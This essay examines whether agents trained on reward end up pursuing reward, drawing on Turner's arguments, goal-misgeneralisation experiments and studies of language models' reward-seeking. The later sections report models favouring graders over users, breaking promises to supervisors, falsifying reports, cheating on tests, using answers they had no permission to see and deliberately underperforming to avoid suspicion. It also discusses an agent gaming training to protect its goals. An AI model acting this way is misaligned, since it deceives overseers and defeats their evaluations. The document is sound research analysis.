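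Reward therefore comes before many of an animal's goals, but *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that evolution, which came earlier still, has no reward to maximise. In its account, an organism's ultimate goal is to persist long enough to reproduce, and its other goals, such as keeping its temperature and acidity within bounds, serve that one. Evolution keeps whatever is viable and doesn't rank grass against grasshoppers, so the paper concludes that the ultimate goal violates the completeness axiom and no single reward can represent it.

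That conclusion doesn't follow, because a ranking of species is different from an animal's ranking of its own options. There may be no fact about whether grass is better than a grasshopper, but a grasshopper never has to choose between them. The reward hypothesis requires each agent's own goals to be complete, and a process that never compares species can still produce animals with complete preferences.

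In its second argument, the paper treats a drive as a limit to respect, not a quantity to maximise, because too much heat or too little water is fatal. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget may then violate independence, as the delivery firm with a carbon limit did. But a lethal temperature limits what actually happens to the body, not an average, so a large penalty for dying can express it. To show that animals have goals like the firm's, researchers would have to find animals that reject a gamble on its own but accept it when it is mixed with a safer one.

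The paper's strongest evidence is about how the brain stores reward. It cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which individual dopamine neurons signalled errors about different features of a situation, instead of all carrying the same number. It also cites work on several separate pathways that carry information about the body's needs to the dopamine system. An observer could still add these signals up and describe the animal as maximising the total, but the brain may not contain a single quantity that acts as reward.

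The paper also traces reward back to set points. A rat's reward for salt depends on the sodium level its body has to maintain, which evolution fixed long before the rat was born. In this sense, a goal defines the reward, but the rat need not represent that goal. Robinson and Berridge's rats could have approached the lever because they remembered the taste of salt and now wanted it, without any idea that their sodium was low.

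## Whether an agent trained on reward has reward as its goal

Reward causes a machine to learn, but the trained machine may or may not pursue reward. For example, a parent might give a child a sticker for every book she finishes. By the end of the summer, the child may be reading for the stories, for the stickers or to please her parent, and it is hard to tell which while she is still getting stickers. The stickers changed her behaviour in all three cases, but she is reading to get them in only one.

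### What a single update does

*Policy-gradient* methods, a common family of training algorithms, make the difference easy to see. The policy is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*. After a trip, the algorithm changes each parameter θ by:

Δθ = η × G × (slope of the log-probability of the actions taken)

Here η is the learning rate, a small constant, and G is the return. The slope measures how much a small increase in θ would raise the log probability of what the agent just did.

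Suppose the parcel robot has only one parameter, θ, and turns left at a junction with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). If θ starts at 0, the probability is 50% and the slope for a left turn is 0.5. The robot turns left, delivers the parcel and gets a return of 10. With η at 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of turning left next time is 62%. A return of 2 would have raised it only to 52.5%, and a return of −10 would have lowered it to 38%.

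After the update, the robot stores a θ of 0.5 but not the return of 10. A return of 5 with a learning rate of 0.2 would have produced the same robot. If the designer stops training now, the robot will still turn left 62% of the time, even though it will never receive another reward.

The update also strengthens whatever else the robot did on the trip. If it happened to beep at the junction, it will beep there more often. Over many trips such accidents tend to average out, and the policy moves towards higher expected return. The robot doesn't need a concept of return for this to happen.

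Many algorithms also train a second network, the *critic*, to predict returns, so the whole system contains a forecast of reward during training. But the policy chooses the actions, and a designer can delete the critic afterwards.

### From cause to goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, credits an earlier essay with the point that reward can optimise an agent without the agent optimising for reward. The argument for this has four premises:

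1. Training selects a policy because it gets reward.
2. The product of a selection process need not pursue what the process selects for.
3. Reward changes the policy between actions, and the policy does not consult it when choosing one.
4. Several different goals would produce the same behaviour in training.

Evolution supports the second premise. It selected people for reproduction, but if people wanted copies of their genes above all else, sperm and egg donation would be far more popular. A bottle cap is also the product of much optimisation, but it has no goals. The fourth premise can be illustrated by an agent that gets reward for reaching the exit of a maze, where every exit is a red door. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour will show which only in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

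The third premise describes the usual set-up correctly, but it doesn't follow that a policy can't pursue reward. An agent can learn about its reward from indirect evidence, just as a grandparent can pursue a grandchild's welfare without ever observing it. A designer could also show the agent a running score, which might improve its judgement of which plans are promising but might also teach it to care about the display. The four premises therefore show that reward need not be the agent's goal, though it still could be.

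Turner makes the bolder prediction that reward probably won't be the main goal of agents trained in this way. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to send reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button press strengthens whatever computations led to the action. While the robot is tidying, those computations concern rubbish and bins, because it has never acted to get the button pressed. It therefore learns to aim for tidy rooms. It may later learn what the button does, but by then it judges the button by the goals it already has. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying, so the robot leaves it alone. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for a similar reason, just as someone who cares about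 her dogs does not want to become a person who ignores them.

The last step requires the robot to understand its own training before it first presses the button. If it presses the button by accident before then, the update will strengthen its tendency to press it. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it.

He also considers the theorems that guarantee that some learning algorithms find the best policy for any reward. He argues that if these applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to get it. The theorems assume that the learner tries everything, and an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. He accepts that agents that plan explicitly for reward, such as AIXI, are an exception. A later note limits the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that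 use no model of the world.

Turner's second claim is that reward doesn't express how good outcomes are, because its role is to reinforce computations. He mentions reward shaping as a counterexample to reading rewards as preferences, and potential-based shaping can indeed change every reward without changing the order of the policies. But the manager can use the return to rank the robot's routes while the algorithm uses the same return to scale updates. The Markov reward theorem concerns only the ranking, so it holds even if Turner is right about what reward does inside a learner.

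### When training favours seeking reward

Several readers thought Turner had dismissed selection too quickly. He had already argued that if reward arrives exactly when the robot reaches its goal, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal, and is no more likely to produce a reward optimiser than an agent that pursues the goal. The readers answered that reward almost never coincides exactly with success at the task. If people rate an agent's work, the agent can usually get slightly higher ratings by working out what they will rate highly than by doing the work as well as possible.

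A small calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a program writes code, and the tests wrongly reject 10% of correct solutions. The program passes 90% of the time when it aims at correct code, and always when it aims at passing the tests. If p is the probability that it aims at the tests, the average policy-gradient push towards doing so more often is proportional to:

p(1 − p) × (1 − 0.9)

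If p is 0, there is no push, which is Turner's point about robots that never think of the button. If p is 1%, the push is 0.00099. If p is 50%, the push is 0.025, about 25 times as strong. If the tests were perfect, the push would be 0 for any p. The strength of the push therefore depends on how often the agent thinks about its reward to begin with and how far the reward departs from the task.

For a network that starts with random parameters, p is close to 0. A language model, however, has already read about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in the original essay that he had not analysed this case, and by 2025 he accepted that such a model could have reward-focused thoughts early in training. That is a large concession, because the question now matters mainly for these models.

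An agent may also seek reward to protect a different goal. Suppose it likes raspberries and knows that its trainer rewards blueberries. Whether it should pick blueberries depends on how it expects training to change it. If every update strengthens the motive behind the rewarded act, the agent should avoid blueberries, or it will start to like them. But if training keeps or discards whole policies, as evolution does with organisms, the agent should pick blueberries so that training keeps it and its taste for raspberries.

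Training is not guaranteed to find a policy even if that policy consistently earns more reward than the alternatives. Another reader pointed out that regularisation, which penalises some networks more than others, can favour a policy that earns slightly less.

Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay on LessWrong, still endorses its basic point that nobody should treat reward maximisation as true by definition. But he considers some forms of reward-seeking very likely, citing Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating on unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. Turner complains in his retrospective that prominent researchers still present trained agents as reward maximisers by default. These positions are compatible, and whether a trained agent seeks reward is a question for experiments.

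### The coin and the cheese

The best-known experiments are by Langosco and colleagues (2022) on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained agent competently pursues, in new situations, something other than what its reward measured. In one experiment, an agent learned to play the video game CoinRun, where it got reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could run skilfully past obstacles to the right-hand end and ignore the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of right behaviour for the wrong reason, and compares it to a medical program that seemed to recognise pneumonia but had partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

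In another experiment, a simulated mouse got reward only when it reached a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse often still went to the corner.

These agents could still run levels and solve mazes, so they had not broken down. But their training reward does not predict what they did, because the agent in CoinRun passed up a reward it could have collected. A designer who describes such an agent as "maximising reward for coins" will predict its behaviour correctly during training but not afterwards.

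The experiments show less clearly what the agents did pursue. An agent that runs right could have the goal of reaching the end of the level or the last wall, or it could be following a habit with no goal behind it. Turner later examined a maze network of this kind and found that the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Its choice seemed to depend on how many steps away the cheese was and how far the cheese was from the corner. He suspected that the network had competing tendencies whose strength varied with the situation. But he and his colleagues could not rule out a single utility function, for example one that values closeness to the corner, adds a bonus for cheese and discounts the future. Since any behaviour maximises some reward, such a function is informative only if it predicts what the mouse will do in new mazes.

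Langosco and colleagues also found that the policy, which chooses actions, and the critic, which predicts reward, could treat the same situation differently. What counts as the agent's goal then depends on which of the two one examines.

We can infer little from this about agents that understand how they are trained. The mouse had no way to learn that a researcher was computing a reward, so it could hardly have pursued one.

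### Language models and their graders

A language model can form a fairly accurate representation of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. They report an example from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. A user asked for an odd number, but other data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. Turner defines a reward optimiser by almost exactly this choice. The researchers picked the example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

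It is difficult to measure how often models trained on reward have reward as their goal, because a model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the task. Telling the model in the prompt that pleasing the grader and doing the task now require different behaviour doesn't help much. Some models identified the set-up as a test, and one chose what the users preferred because it predicted that graders would reward that choice.

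Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. In the documents for one copy, OpenAI's grader prefers one way of building a list in Python and the users prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured:

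gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

If the first copy uses a style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents describe what each party likes but not how AI models behave, so a copy can't produce the gap by imitating models in the documents.

The test needs the second party, because an earlier version that used documents about one authority at a time failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted that style.

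To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The test identified all three correctly on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's tendency to favour the grader. A small gap in one model is therefore poor evidence, and changes in the gap during training are more informative.

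They applied the test to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap grew whenever the grader was one of the two parties, and changed comparatively little otherwise. The growth was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

The effect was larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

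| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late model had wanted above all to finish the task, it would have broken its promise in both conditions. If it had valued honesty for its own sake, or wanted what the leadership wanted, it would have kept its promise in the first condition. Its supposed knowledge of the grader predicts its behaviour much better than any of these goals. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

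The 87% is close to how often the late model broke its promise before it read any of the documents. So the model already behaved as if finishing was what counted, and the documents about a grader that rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader valued honesty did change its behaviour.

No reward reached the model while it read the documents. *Reward as evidence* offers one way to make sense of this. In the standard picture, reward both teaches the agent and is its target. de Font Reaulx contrasts this with a picture in which reward is an observation about some underlying value, so other information can also directly change what an agent wants. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without taking a bite. o3's desire for approval may have stayed the same, with only its view of how to get approval changing.

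### Cheating, approval and reward

Developers often find that models cheat, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This *reward hacking* does not by itself show that a model seeks reward. A model might have learned the narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, just as the robot learned to beep at a junction.

Højmark and colleagues used their method to test whether learning to cheat reflects a broader tendency, using two models that other researchers had trained to cheat. On a choice of programming style unrelated to cheating, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat therefore made both models more responsive to graders in general, but to very different degrees.

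The prompt can also affect what a model learns from reward. Højmark and colleagues cite studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues from 2025, in which training models to cheat made them behave worse in unrelated situations. *Inoculation prompting* partly prevented this by reducing the conflict between the instructions and the rewarded behaviour. If rewarding the same cheating in the same way can produce different dispositions, a developer can't predict what the trained model will pursue from the reward function alone.

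Other evidence comes from what models write and do. When Højmark and colleagues ran their reward-seeking tests on an early and a late stage of o3, the models reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. This fits a desire for a high score, but a model with almost any other goal that depends on passing would also have reason to learn about the tests.

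A case involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos is harder to describe as score maximisation. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A model whose only goal was the highest score would have submitted the correct answers, unless it expected a checker to take the points away. A goal of avoiding suspicion explains the choice more directly.

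Some evidence about whether models store anything like reward comes from their internals. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the model was using the representation to get reward, but not that it contained a copy of the reward function or that reward was its final aim.

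When these models seek reward at all, they seem to pursue the approval of a grader they imagine. That approval differs from the number that a training algorithm uses to scale its updates. In the promise test, there was no such number, and the grader existed only in invented documents. Højmark and colleagues did not offer the models a way to control the reward signal without pleasing anyone, so their results don't show whether a model would choose approval or the reward signal.

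They also don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. An employee who loves praise and one who needs a reference will both flatter the manager, but the second may stop once the reference arrives. The agent that picks blueberries to protect its taste for raspberries is like the second employee. A developer who describes both models as maximising reward will predict the same behaviour for both, and will be wrong about one of them once the grader no longer has power over it.

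A model also need not have the same goal on every task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model may try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only when a coding problem resembles its training. A reward function that predicts the code such a model writes could be useless for predicting the advice it gives.
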